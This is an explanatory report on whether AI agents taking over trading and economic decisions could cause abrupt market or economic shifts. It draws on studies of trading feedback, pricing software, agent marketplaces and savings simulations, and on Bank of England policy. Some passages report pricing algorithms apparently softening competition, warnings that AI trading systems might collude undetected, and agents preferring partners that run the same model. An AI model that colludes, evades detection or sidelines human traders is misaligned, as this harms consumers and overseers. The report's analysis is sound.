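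In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated the share of price moves triggered by other moves in S&P 500 futures, the same market that crashed in 2010. The share rose from about 30 percent in 1998 to more than 70 percent from 2007 onwards. At those shares, each piece of outside news went from causing about 1.4 price moves to more than 3.3. They linked the rise to the spread of automated trading.

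In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud examined trading in the same futures from 1998 to 2011 and found a ratio close to 1 in every period. They argued that the market had always been near the critical point, including when people did most of the trading, and that automation had made reactions faster but not more numerous.

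The results differ mainly because the methods allow different lengths of time for one price move to trigger another. Filimonov and Sornette's method gave weight only to quick reactions, while Hardiman and colleagues also counted reactions that came hours or days later. Suppose that each move triggers 0.9 others on average in both 1998 and 2010, but that a third of them follow within a minute in 1998 and four fifths in 2010. A method that counts only the first minute would show a rise from 0.30 to 0.72, even though the true ratio stayed at 0.9.

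However, price moves also cluster because news arrives unevenly, with busy mornings and quiet lunchtimes. A method that allows for slow reactions can mistake this clustering for moves triggering one another. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2015), Filimonov and Sornette showed that random events whose average rate changes from time to time can produce an estimate near 1 when the true ratio is zero. Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette later allowed the rate of outside events to vary, and rejected the idea that the markets they studied were at a critical point.

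The dispute leaves three possibilities: the ratio rose gradually but stayed below 1, it was close to 1 all along, or it was well below 1 and only seemed higher. None of these involves a market crossing a critical point as people left. The second would still be worrying, because a slight increase in feedback is enough to make a market near n = 1 unstable. But it would also mean that markets have been close to instability for a long time, under both human and automated trading.

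### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The field evidence makes it unlikely that a large share of machine trading is dangerous in itself. It is much weaker evidence about AI agents, because they would replace different people. The programs in these studies mostly took over fast trading and order execution. Slower traders remained and bought the falling French shares in 2013, much as human traders bought dollars after the yen's jumps in 2007. AI agents that decide what an asset is worth could replace these buyers, and no study of earlier automation shows what a crash looks like without them.

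Similarity could also do more harm among AI agents. Programs that compare three exchange rates are all checking the same arithmetic, so it helps if they agree, but agents that interpret a government's budget have no such check. The CNA commentary describes a hypothetical case in which thousands of agents read an ambiguous budget as bad news because they all run on a few related models. They sell the country's bonds and its borrowing costs rise, which makes its finances as weak as the agents had assumed. The currency data could not reveal this kind of shared error.

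The ability to reason could make a market safer in other cases. The program that sold futures in 2010 ignored price. An AI agent with the same task might have detected that buyers were disappearing and stopped selling, but AI agents that were buying might also have detected this and withdrawn. High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern while the price fell in 2010, so their behavior on three ordinary days was a good guide to their behavior in the crash. Such measurements would be less reliable, and perhaps useless, for agents that change strategy when conditions change.

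Prediction markets may be the first place to study this outside a simulation. Every contract eventually pays a known amount, so researchers can check how accurate its price was. They could compare contracts that attract many AI agents with similar contracts that attract few, and see whether prices become less accurate gradually or all at once as the agents' share grows. They would need to know how much each agent trades as well as how many wallets agents own.

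## The claim applied to the whole economy

The broad form of the claim is that the economy would change abruptly if AI agents came to make most decisions about hiring, ordering parts, production and shipping. Evidence from trading does not necessarily apply here, because contracts on a prediction market can change hands in seconds, while most economic activity is slower.

One reason is that feedback takes months in a supply chain, whereas a fall in price in a futures market can lead to more selling within seconds. If carmakers' purchasing agents all cut their orders for steel, the mills lay off workers, those workers buy fewer cars, and the agents then cut their orders again. Contracts slow the loop further because they fix many wages, rents and supply prices for a year or more. Production also has physical limits, so a factory can't double its output overnight the way a trader can sell everything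 he owns at once. Even if people made none of the decisions, they would still own the firms and consume what the firms produce.

But none of this rules out a phase transition. The herding equation has no time scale, so whether a majority sustains itself depends on how strongly its members influence one another, not on how fast they act. A slow economy would change slowly, which would give governments more time to notice and respond. The order parameter would also be different. It might be firms' profit margins, the number of firms, or the share of sales that goes to human suppliers, rather than herding or market depth.

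### Arguments for a change in kind

Hadfield and Koh describe several ways AI agents differ from the buyers and sellers in standard economic models. One is that nobody can be sure what an agent is trying to achieve, because training shapes its goals in ways its developers can't fully inspect. An agent shopping for someone will therefore sometimes buy the wrong thing.

Hadfield and Koh expect AI errors to be more correlated than human ones because firms will run copies of the same agent. Independent errors would largely cancel out in a large market, but correlated errors could stop prices from reflecting what people want. The damage would grow smoothly as the errors became more correlated, as it would with the shared errors of trading models.

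AI agents might also be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find. A program can then prove that it will cooperate if the other side does, while a person can only promise to. Hadfield and Koh cite work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, which shows that such programs can sustain cooperation even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side would normally do better by betraying the other. A group that relied on this kind of proof could not include a human, who has no code to show, so some arrangements might become possible only once every member is a machine.

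Hadfield and Koh discuss two models with drastic outcomes. In one, by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge or split. As AI makes it cheaper to keep unrelated skills within one firm, and similar skills become valuable in different markets, the economy goes through a "sudden phase transition" from many specialised firms to a few large ones. This is a phase transition in the relevant sense, but its control parameter is the cost of running a diverse firm. Software that helped human managers coordinate could lower that cost equally well while humans stayed in the loop.

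In the other model, by Ely and Szentes, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the rest. These fast-copying machines spread until the economy produces only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows where such an economy would settle but gives little indication of how abruptly it would get there.

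In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He tentatively inferred that another mode might appear within a century and double output in a matter of days.

Adding a fast-growing sector to a slow-growing one doesn't create a critical point, even though the change of mode looks like a break on a chart that covers thousands of years. Suppose that the existing economy doubles every 15 years and a new sector run by AI doubles every year. The new sector would go from 1 to 99 percent of output in about 14 years, and the overall growth rate would rise smoothly. If the new sector doubled every month, the same change would take about 13 months. People living through such an extremely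 fast crossover might not care about the distinction between it and a phase transition.

Hanson's fit also suggests that the industrial revolution was a smoother change than the shift to farming because industry complemented farming, whereas farming replaced hunting. A transition to AI agents could likewise be smoother if they work alongside human-run production than if they replace it. Still, three growth modes are very few to extrapolate from, and estimates of output in the distant past are rough.

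*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, expects a deep change without a sudden break. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose leverage, even if no single step is dramatic. Losing leverage in one area makes it harder to keep in others. A firm that no longer needs workers, for example, can use its wealth to lobby for laws that suit it, while its former workers can no longer threaten to strike.

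Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible. That resembles hysteresis, but they don't propose a critical value at which it begins. If they are right, researchers looking for a sudden jump would miss the most important change while it was happening.

### Petrol stations that both use pricing software

The best field evidence of something like a threshold comes from German petrol stations, which gained wide access to algorithmic pricing software in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) identifies likely adopters by abrupt changes in how each station set its prices, because the researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect their local market to change, so the researchers used decisions made at brand headquarters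 to isolate the software's effect.

In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. They then looked at markets with exactly two stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in market margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

Margins did not rise if even one station kept its old way of pricing. If each adopter had contributed separately, one adopter would have raised margins by about 14 percent. Harrington (2024) quotes a later abstract of the study that reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

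Stations without competitors gained nothing, so the software did not simply find better prices for each station on its own. More likely, the programs competed less aggressively with one another, as some trading programs learn to do. The result supports the idea that removing the last human from a market can matter more than removing the first.

It doesn't follow that the whole petrol market would jump. If a share φ of stations adopted at random, both stations would use the software in φ² of the two-station markets. The average rise in margins across those markets would be:

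28% × φ²

That gives 7 percent when half of the stations have adopted and about 18 percent when four fifths have. The national figure rises smoothly even though the change in each town is sharp. If the pattern required every seller to adopt, it would also be rarer in markets with more sellers. With 20 sellers per market and 90 percent adoption, every seller would have adopted in only about 12 percent of markets.

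However, adoption isn't random when a brand's headquarters decides for many stations. If the other station in many two-station towns already used the software, one such decision could raise margins in all those towns at about the same time. Concentrated ownership would cause the rise, and the number of machines in the country might barely change.

The study is a limited test of the claim. With two stations, there are only three possible levels of adoption (neither, one or both), which is too few to estimate a critical point. The measure of adoption also comes from pricing behaviour, which doesn't show how often a manager overruled the software.

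### Buying from whoever answers first

Researchers have begun to build test markets in which AI agents buy and sell goods and services other than financial assets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one created at Microsoft. The market's larger version has 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent looks for a business that offers everything the customer wants at the lowest price. It searches the market, messages the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays.

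When a perfect search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Outcomes were worse with an ordinary keyword search. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

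The agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues report that responding quickly gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest they found was 4.5-fold. They warn that businesses could gain more from answering faster than from improving what they sell.

Their separate test of search rankings used three identical businesses. If the businesses in the timing test were identical too, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first offer, and the result shows only that agents don't wait to compare offers. But combined with the losses from longer search results, it suggests that agents could often settle for a poor match.

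This habit could push human sellers out of a market well before machines are in the majority. Suppose that a buyer's agent asks ten sellers for offers and takes the first, and that every AI seller answers before any human. A human seller has a chance only if the other nine are human as well:

| AI share of sellers | Ten sellers asked | Three sellers asked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 81% |
| 30% | 4% | 49% |
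| 50% | 0.2% | 25% |

If buyers asked ten sellers, human sellers would lose nearly all their sales while they were still 70 percent of the sellers. This is a steep crossover with no fixed critical share, because the curve shifts towards zero as buyers ask more sellers. A rule that made agents wait an hour before choosing would remove much of the effect. Bansal and colleagues had only AI agents in their market, so they could not observe what happens to human sellers.

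*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets of AI agents with an earlier human experiment that had nearly the same rules. The markets are for expert services, in which the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. About 50 to 60 percent of human sellers took part. Among AI agents, participation was often close to complete, but a much smaller group of sellers got most of the business. The comparison includes no markets that mix people and AI agents, so it can't show how abruptly trade would become concentrated as agents replaced people.

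Part of the problem may be missing rules. A stock exchange uses an order book to determine who trades with whom. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing standards let AI agents connect to a service, pay for it and prove who they are, but none yet determines who gets something that many agents want at once. Without such a rule, it may go to the fastest agent.

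### A labour market for AI agents

AI agents could also hire one another. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a test market in which 25 agents, running on five language models, trade work such as coding, data queries and document editing. Each agent receives tasks, pays another agent to do them, and bids for other agents' tasks. It must pay a contractor at least half the agreed price and can decide whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

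Over 24 rounds, trade raised the value of each completed task, minus the cost of computing, to 1.58 times what it was when agents did all their own tasks. Wealth was also more evenly spread. But the agents judged mediocre work poorly, and they underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was objectively good enough.

The largest change came when Liu and colleagues told agents which model their trading partners ran on. Trade between different models fell sharply as agents turned to partners that ran on the same model, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. Every participant was a machine throughout, so a change in the rules was enough to reorganise the market. The researchers only switched this information on or off. Revealing it to a growing fraction of agents would show whether the market splits gradually or at a particular point.

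If AI agents also preferred one another to people, human workers could lose customers faster than their skills alone would justify. This is a guess, because the experiment had no human workers. It is still a reason to be careful with rules that require every trader to disclose whether it is a machine. Disclosure helps people hold agents accountable, but agents could also use it to avoid people.

### A simulated collapse of human suppliers

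*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most dramatic result for goods and services. It simulates a market for creative work with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. In each of 200 periods, a creator can carry on as before, learn new skills, adopt AI or leave. Creators learn by trial and error which choice pays best.

When cheap AI work arrives, human incomes fall, and between periods 40 and 60 human creators almost vanish. The market then partly recovers and settles with 18 percent of the original number of human creators, who hold 16.4 percent of the market. These creators have shifted from technical skill towards originality, where AI models improve more slowly.

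The low price of AI does not explain the collapse by itself. In a version of the model without any adjustment over time, human creators sell to 14.4 percent of consumers before AI arrives and 12.8 percent afterwards. They lose only about a ninth of their customers, because most AI buyers are people who previously bought nothing. The near-extinction comes from assumptions about how people adjust:

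- People learn new skills very slowly. Their rate is 0.008 per period, while the AI models' technical skill improves at 0.10 or 0.12, depending on which of the paper's two lists of settings applies.
- Creators have limited savings and must leave when these run out.
- AI work costs 5 percent as much as human work from the start, so the loss of income arrives before anyone has had time to adapt.

Savings could determine how sudden the collapse looks. If every creator loses one unit per period and has between 40 and 60 units saved, they all leave within 20 periods of one another. If their savings range from 20 to 200 units, their departures spread over 180 periods. Unemployment benefits or part-time work elsewhere would have a similar effect.

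The partial recovery is also less of a finding than it seems, because Zhang and Zhang used a search program to choose settings under which some people, but not all, would survive. The program penalised settings that wiped out human creators before period 40, which may be one reason the collapse begins just after that. The settings also let new creators enter, so some of the "survivors" could be newcomers.

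Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the average price fell by 72.3 percent, but the listed prices are 2.32 for human work before AI and 1.10 for AI work afterwards. Even if every customer had switched to AI, the average price would have fallen by only 53 percent.

Zhang and Zhang use "sharp phase transition" to describe the dividing line, at one moment, between consumers who care little about quality and choose AI and those who care a lot and choose people. The collapse is temporary and ends while AI is still cheap, so it is better described as a failure to adjust in time than as a move to a new phase. Finding a critical point would require varying the cost of AI or the speed of human learning, in markets with many more than 50 creators, and checking whether the final human share jumped.

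### The case for continuity

An economy of AI agents may turn out much like the present one because the agents work for people. Their owners have different budgets and wants, which should keep the agents from all doing the same thing. An owner who gets bad results can switch to another agent. Firms already manage employees whose goals differ from their own, and they could manage AI agents with similar tools, such as spending limits and audits.

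The law could help preserve this arrangement by holding owners responsible. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that signs a contract to be registered to a person or firm responsible for its actions. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent with a broad instruction to make money may do many things its owner did not foresee. As an alternative, they discuss treating agents like corporations, which can own assets and be sued. That would compensate victims, but it would also let agents trade without any person being answerable for their decisions. Neither system exists yet, so for now the law slows adoption mainly by making cautious firms unsure of their risk.

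Adoption is also uneven. Large banks had barely begun to delegate important decisions to agents by early 2026, while some individuals already let agents trade unsupervised. If ten industries each changed abruptly but in different years, national statistics would show a gradual change. Staggered adoption would protect the economy less if the industries depended on the same few models, because one faulty update could affect them all at once.

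Nobody has yet reliably measured how far delegation, the control parameter for the wide claim, has gone across the economy. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, gather official and industry figures on AI use, investment, robots and electricity demand. They find that AI use is accelerating, but stress that these figures do not measure how many decisions people have fully handed over.

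People can also simply decline to buy from machines. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, analyse a model in which money spent on an AI agent's services returns to a person only if the agent buys something from her. Let a be the benefit she gets from a dollar spent on her own production, b the benefit from a dollar spent on the AI's services, and q the fraction of its money that the AI spends on her. In the long run, she gains by buying from the AI only if:

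q > a / (b − a)

Since q can't exceed 1, b must be at least twice a. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 1.8, so the AI's service is 80 percent better than what she can do for herself. Even if the AI spends everything it earns on her work, buying only from it leaves her with half of the money in circulation, so her benefit is 0.9. If she relies on herself, she ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1, so she is better off not buying from the AI.

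The same model can also produce an abrupt change instead of a gradual one. If b is 2.5, she should buy nothing from the AI while it spends less than two thirds of its money on her, and buy everything from it once it spends more. When the AI gains equally from her work, no trade and full trade are both stable. An economy could therefore stay with human suppliers for a long time and then switch quickly. The control parameter is how useful the two sides are to each other, which can change even if the number of machines doesn't.

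The model leaves out ownership, which weakens its conclusion in the other direction. If people own the company that runs the AI, its profits come back to them as dividends even when the AI buys nothing from them. But these shareholders may not be the people who lost their customers.

### When owners stop checking

The case for continuity depends heavily on owners noticing when their agents serve them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this on a small scale with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, an AI model interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to trade with the others. Nobody could approve or stop a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods.

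The market worked well on the whole. People rated the deals as fair, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. The agents also made mistakes that a quick check would have caught, such as buying one owner the same snowboard he already had.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large given that the median price was $12.

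The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for those with the stronger one. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred those with the weaker, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

The participants reviewed the results afterward and still could not tell which agent had served them worse, which casts doubt on the idea that owners will replace bad agents. Approving each deal beforehand might not have helped much either. They might have looked harder if more money had been at stake, or if the weaker agents' deals had been real. In a large market, owners could also compare prices on other websites.

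Some employees told their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard. Anthropic found that these instructions had no significant effect on sales or prices once it controlled for the tougher sellers' higher asking prices. The agents did, however, follow their owners' wishes about what to buy and sell. If the same holds in larger markets, people's tastes will still shape what agents trade, but a few models could determine how the agents bargain, even if those agents work for many people.

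## When a sudden change would threaten stability, and what could stop it

A market can change abruptly without becoming dangerous, as when accurate machines ended bubbles in the forecasting example. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, treats a financial system as stable if it keeps supplying vital services to households and businesses and absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them. By that standard, a change's speed matters less than its effect on the people and firms that depend on the market.

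A sudden change can do harm even if it makes prices more accurate. If well-informed AI agents brought an overpriced share down to its true value in one afternoon, investors who had borrowed to buy at the old price might go bankrupt.

A gradual trend can also end in a crisis. If the feedback strength r starts at 0.5 and market depth shrinks by 7 percent a year while nothing else changes, the multiplier on a shock rises from 2 to 3.6 after five years and about 26 after nine. In the tenth year r passes 1, and any bad news can start a crash.

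### What turns a price fall into damage

Borrowed money is the most familiar danger, because it forces investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of bonds, bought with £20 million of its own money and £80 million of loans, and its lender lets it hold bonds worth up to five times its own money. If bond prices fall by 4 percent, the bonds are worth £96 million and the fund's own money shrinks to £16 million. It may now hold only £80 million of bonds, so it has to sell £16 million worth. In general, a fund at its limit of L times its own money must sell L − 1 times what it lost.

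These sales can push the price down further. If such funds together own £10 billion of bonds, a 1 percent fall costs them £100 million and forces them to sell £400 million. If the market's depth is £500 million for each 1 percent, those sales lower the price by another 0.8 percent. So r is 0.8, and the original fall could grow to five times its size if nobody else bought. This can happen whether people or machines run the funds.

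The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a substantial increase in borrowing in share markets, especially by hedge funds, and rapid growth in exchange-traded funds that borrow to multiply an index's returns. A fund that promises double the daily return has to sell after every fall to keep its promise. Regulators could measure the danger by asking the banks that lend to these funds how much each fund would have to sell after a fall of 5, 10 or 20 percent, and adding up the answers.

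Sales are harmful only if they are large compared with what the market can absorb. A good measure of the risk would compare the amount that AI agents would sell on one common signal with the standing offers to buy in the worst few minutes of recent years. Offers on a quiet day are a poor guide, because standing offers to buy nearly vanished during the 2010 crash.

The fall also lasts longer if nobody steps in to buy. Slower traders eventually bought in the French crashes. Exchanges that record who is trading could check after every sharp fall who bought, how soon and how much. If the same few investors did most of the buying each time, the market would depend on their staying. An AI agent with its own cash and an independent view of the asset's value would serve as well as a human buyer, but one that interpreted the same news in the same way as the sellers would not.

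A crash does more damage if it reaches payments and credit. Hedge funds often borrow against British government bonds (gilts) through short-term loans called repos. NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* reports net borrowing of about £200 billion in this market. Forced sales of gilts would raise the government's borrowing costs, and mortgage rates could rise as a result.

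AI agents could create another link by moving people's savings. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee's view in November that such agents could speed up deposit flows and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. A bank that can raise £1 billion a day by selling assets can survive £5 billion of withdrawals spread over a week, but perhaps not the same amount in an hour. Banks could measure their exposure by recording what fraction of deposits an agent can move without asking the account holder.

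### A simulation of AI-managed savings

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) combines several of these conditions in a simulation of clients whose AI agents manage their savings. Each agent assesses 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves.

The risk check causes most of the instability. Half of the agents have a volatility target, a rule that cuts a client's shareholdings when prices swing too much. For a client who normally keeps 60 percent of her savings in shares, the target is 12 percent a year. If the agent estimates that her portfolio's volatility has risen to 16 percent, it sells a quarter of her shares. Thirty percent of the agents halve a client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15 percent.

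Kohli took share returns from 8,312 days of real trading between 1990 and 2022, and the market shares of AI providers from data on chatbot use, where one company had 80.5 percent. Orders move prices by a square-root rule:

price change = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed orders / daily trading volume)

Selling four times as much of a share only doubles the fall in its price. If the share normally moves 2 percent a day, selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers the price by 1 percent, and selling a full day's volume lowers it by 2 percent.

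Kohli's main outcome is a tail loss, the five-day fall caused by the agents themselves that is exceeded only 1 percent of the time. This loss was 0.62 percent of the index when AI agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. Each doubling of the agents' share raised the loss by about 40 percent across this range, and Kohli finds no critical share within it.

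But this smoothness comes largely from the square-root rule. If selling grows in proportion to the agents' share and the price falls with the square root of selling, losses should grow with roughly the square root of that share, as they did. The rule also weakens feedback as selling grows, which makes a sudden change less likely. Two other settings limit large crashes. Agents can't trade more than a day's normal volume in any stock, and they can't push the market down further on a day when it has already fallen 7 percent.

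Kohli also derives what would happen if price falls were proportional to sales. There would then be a critical share:

α* = D / (πελ)

Here D is depth, π is the fraction of AI-managed wealth that follows an automatic selling rule, ε is how strongly the rule responds to a price fall, and λ is the price impact for a given depth. In a simulation of this version in which every agent followed such a rule, the tail loss rose from 3.1 percent to 10.5 percent as the agents' share grew from 5 to 20 percent. Even at a 20 percent share, Kohli estimates r at no more than 0.06. If r kept growing in proportion to the share, it would reach only 0.3 when AI agents managed the entire market.

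The study is therefore evidence that crashes would worsen gradually with moderate adoption, but it provides little evidence about what would happen as people leave the market. The agents' share never exceeds 20 percent in these tests, and all other investors are represented only by the rule that converts orders into price changes, so they can't run out of cash, panic or leave. The AI agents also follow fixed rules instead of running on a language model.

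In the simulation, a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the effect of AI agents. Over ten simulated years, annual volatility was 19.5 percent without them and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market. The damage was concentrated in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI agents managing 10 percent of the market, the total fall grew from 39.7 percent to about 48 percent. In a replay of 2008, a slower decline, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final low was slightly less deep.

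### Why a wider choice of models did not help

Kohli then tested ways of reducing the tail loss, with AI agents managing 5 percent of the market.

| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | None detectable |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when they trade heavily | −35% |
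| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

Adding providers did little partly because different AI models already agree a good deal. Kohli calculates how many independent investors would have views as varied as those of a very large number of AI-advised clients:

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H))

Here h is the part of each view that reflects the client's own circumstances, ρ is the part of the models' views that all providers share, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, the result is 2.0. An unlimited number of equally sized providers would raise it only to 3.5.

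A more basic reason is that the models mostly influence which shares agents own. An agent that sells one company's shares to buy another's barely moves the index. The index falls when agents reduce their total shareholdings, which they do because their risk rules all respond to the same rise in volatility. Clients of different AI providers therefore sell at the same time.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. Varying its settings cut the tail loss by 65 percent when every agent had a volatility target, but had no clear effect when every agent sold after losses. Slower trading worked better for agents that sold after losses, cutting the tail loss by 34 percent.

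In some of Kohli's runs, the index fell less when one provider dominated, but this is no reason to favour a monopoly. Under the square-root rule, a new sale moves a share's price less if unabsorbed orders for that share have already built up, and agents with similar views create such build-ups. When Kohli made price falls proportional to sales, the apparent benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero.

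The common advice to diversify models still makes sense as protection against a fault in one of them. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The index fell by 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of clients, but by only 0.19 percent when it served 10 percent. But when the false information reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of how many providers there were. Wang and Saxena's mixed markets crashed for a similar reason, when three different models sold after the same headline.

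Model choice and automation may also be harder to separate in practice than in the simulation. If firms asked the same language model to write their risk rules, they could end up with similar settings as well as similar views. Somebody would then have to check the rules as well as the names of the providers to make sure the settings varied.

Kohli proposes that regulators track how much AI agents trade in total, along with volatility and price impact. In 240 simulated markets with varied settings, an index built from these figures explained 56 percent of the variation in later tail losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, and the concentration of AI providers explained none of it. Advice platforms could combine their totals without revealing any client's trades. The index still needs to be tested on real trading, because Kohli built both the index and the markets it predicts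 around the same pricing rule.

### What central banks and regulators have proposed

The Bank of England has discussed stopping AI-driven trading across a whole market, but has not proposed a rule. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". A circuit breaker halts or limits trading for everyone, while a kill switch usually cuts off particular programs. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

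She presented these as questions for research. In Project Logos, the Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project could test Kohli's main finding directly by giving the agents different models but identical risk rules, and then identical models but different risk rules.

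Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has raised similar concerns for longer. In a May 2024 speech, he warned that AI trading systems might collude in ways that escape detection or make markets more volatile, and said that heads of trading would be held responsible (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he again warned of collusion and volatility, and of a threat to the supply of standing offers that lets others trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

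In its November assessment, the committee still found little use of AI agents in the most important financial functions, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 46 percent of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much the agents trade.

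International guidance has so far concentrated on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These practices could prevent a faulty agent from reaching the market, but they would do less to prevent Kohli's crashes, in which every agent works as intended and protects its own client. Preventing those crashes would require someone to examine all the firms' risk rules together.

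### Falls that a trading pause misses

Existing circuit breakers work at particular speeds. For example, the US rule that Wang and Saxena copied pauses trading in a share only after its price has spent 15 seconds at the limit, 5 percent below its five-minute average.

Suppose a share has traded at $100 and a burst of selling pushes it down to its $95 limit in half a second. If the price returns to $99 five seconds later, trading never pauses. The limit still helps, because nobody can trade below $95. But anyone who sold at $95 has lost money, and automatic orders to sell at $97 or $96 have already gone through. Many of the sub-second jumps are too small to reach the limit.

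The rule can also miss a slow fall, as it did in Wang and Saxena's runs. If a share falls steadily by 1 percent a minute, the five-minute average stays only about 2.5 percent above the current price. The price never reaches the limit, although the share loses 18 percent in 20 minutes. The rule therefore pauses trading when the price falls too fast for the average to follow and stays at the limit for the full 15 seconds.

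A separate US rule halts all share trading once the market falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. It would apply to a slow crash that hit most large companies, but not to one confined to a few.

A shorter wait before a pause begins would catch more fast falls but would also stop trading more often after harmless ones. For a jump that reverses within seconds, a price limit makes more sense than a pause because the danger would pass before anyone could use the extra time. A pause is more useful when human buyers need several minutes to find out what has happened and arrange the money to buy.

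### The costs of stopping trade

A halt can hurt people who urgently need to sell, and they may rush to do so before it begins. Suppose that a share stands at $95, and a trader has to sell it soon to repay a loan. She expects to get $97 in an hour if the market stays open, but only $88 tomorrow if a halt stops her from selling today. If the chance of a halt is p, she should wait only if:

97 × (1 − p) + 88 × p > 95

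This holds when p is below about 22 percent. Above that, she should sell at once, and her sale makes a halt more likely. If many traders are in her position, either they all wait and the halt never comes, or they all sell and trigger it. A rule meant to prevent a sudden collapse can therefore create its own tipping point. AI agents might reach it more abruptly than people, because they can all know the exact threshold and may estimate p in the same way.

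China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with this. Its new rule closed the share market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on two days in the first week, and the authorities suspended the rule. The halts may have encouraged the selling, but worries about the Chinese economy and currency also pushed prices down.

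Kohli's simulated cap on agents' trading would be a milder measure than a halt. It takes effect once the agents' net trades reach 20 percent of normal volume, and then limits them to 10 percent. Used alone, it took effect on 14.6 percent of days, which would make it a routine part of trading rather than an emergency measure. When the agents also spread out their trades and had different risk rules, it took effect on only 0.7 percent of days. But Kohli's agents can't anticipate the cap, so the simulation can't show whether real agents would trade earlier to avoid it.

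A kill switch that removes AI agents has a different drawback, because it removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose that traders want to sell 100,000 shares and buy 90,000, and that AI agents account for 70 percent of the selling and 80 percent of the buying. Without the agents, people want to sell 30,000 shares and buy 18,000. The excess of shares for sale grows from 10,000 to 12,000, in a market with far fewer standing offers. Before using such a switch, an exchange would need to know whether the agents were buying more than they were selling.

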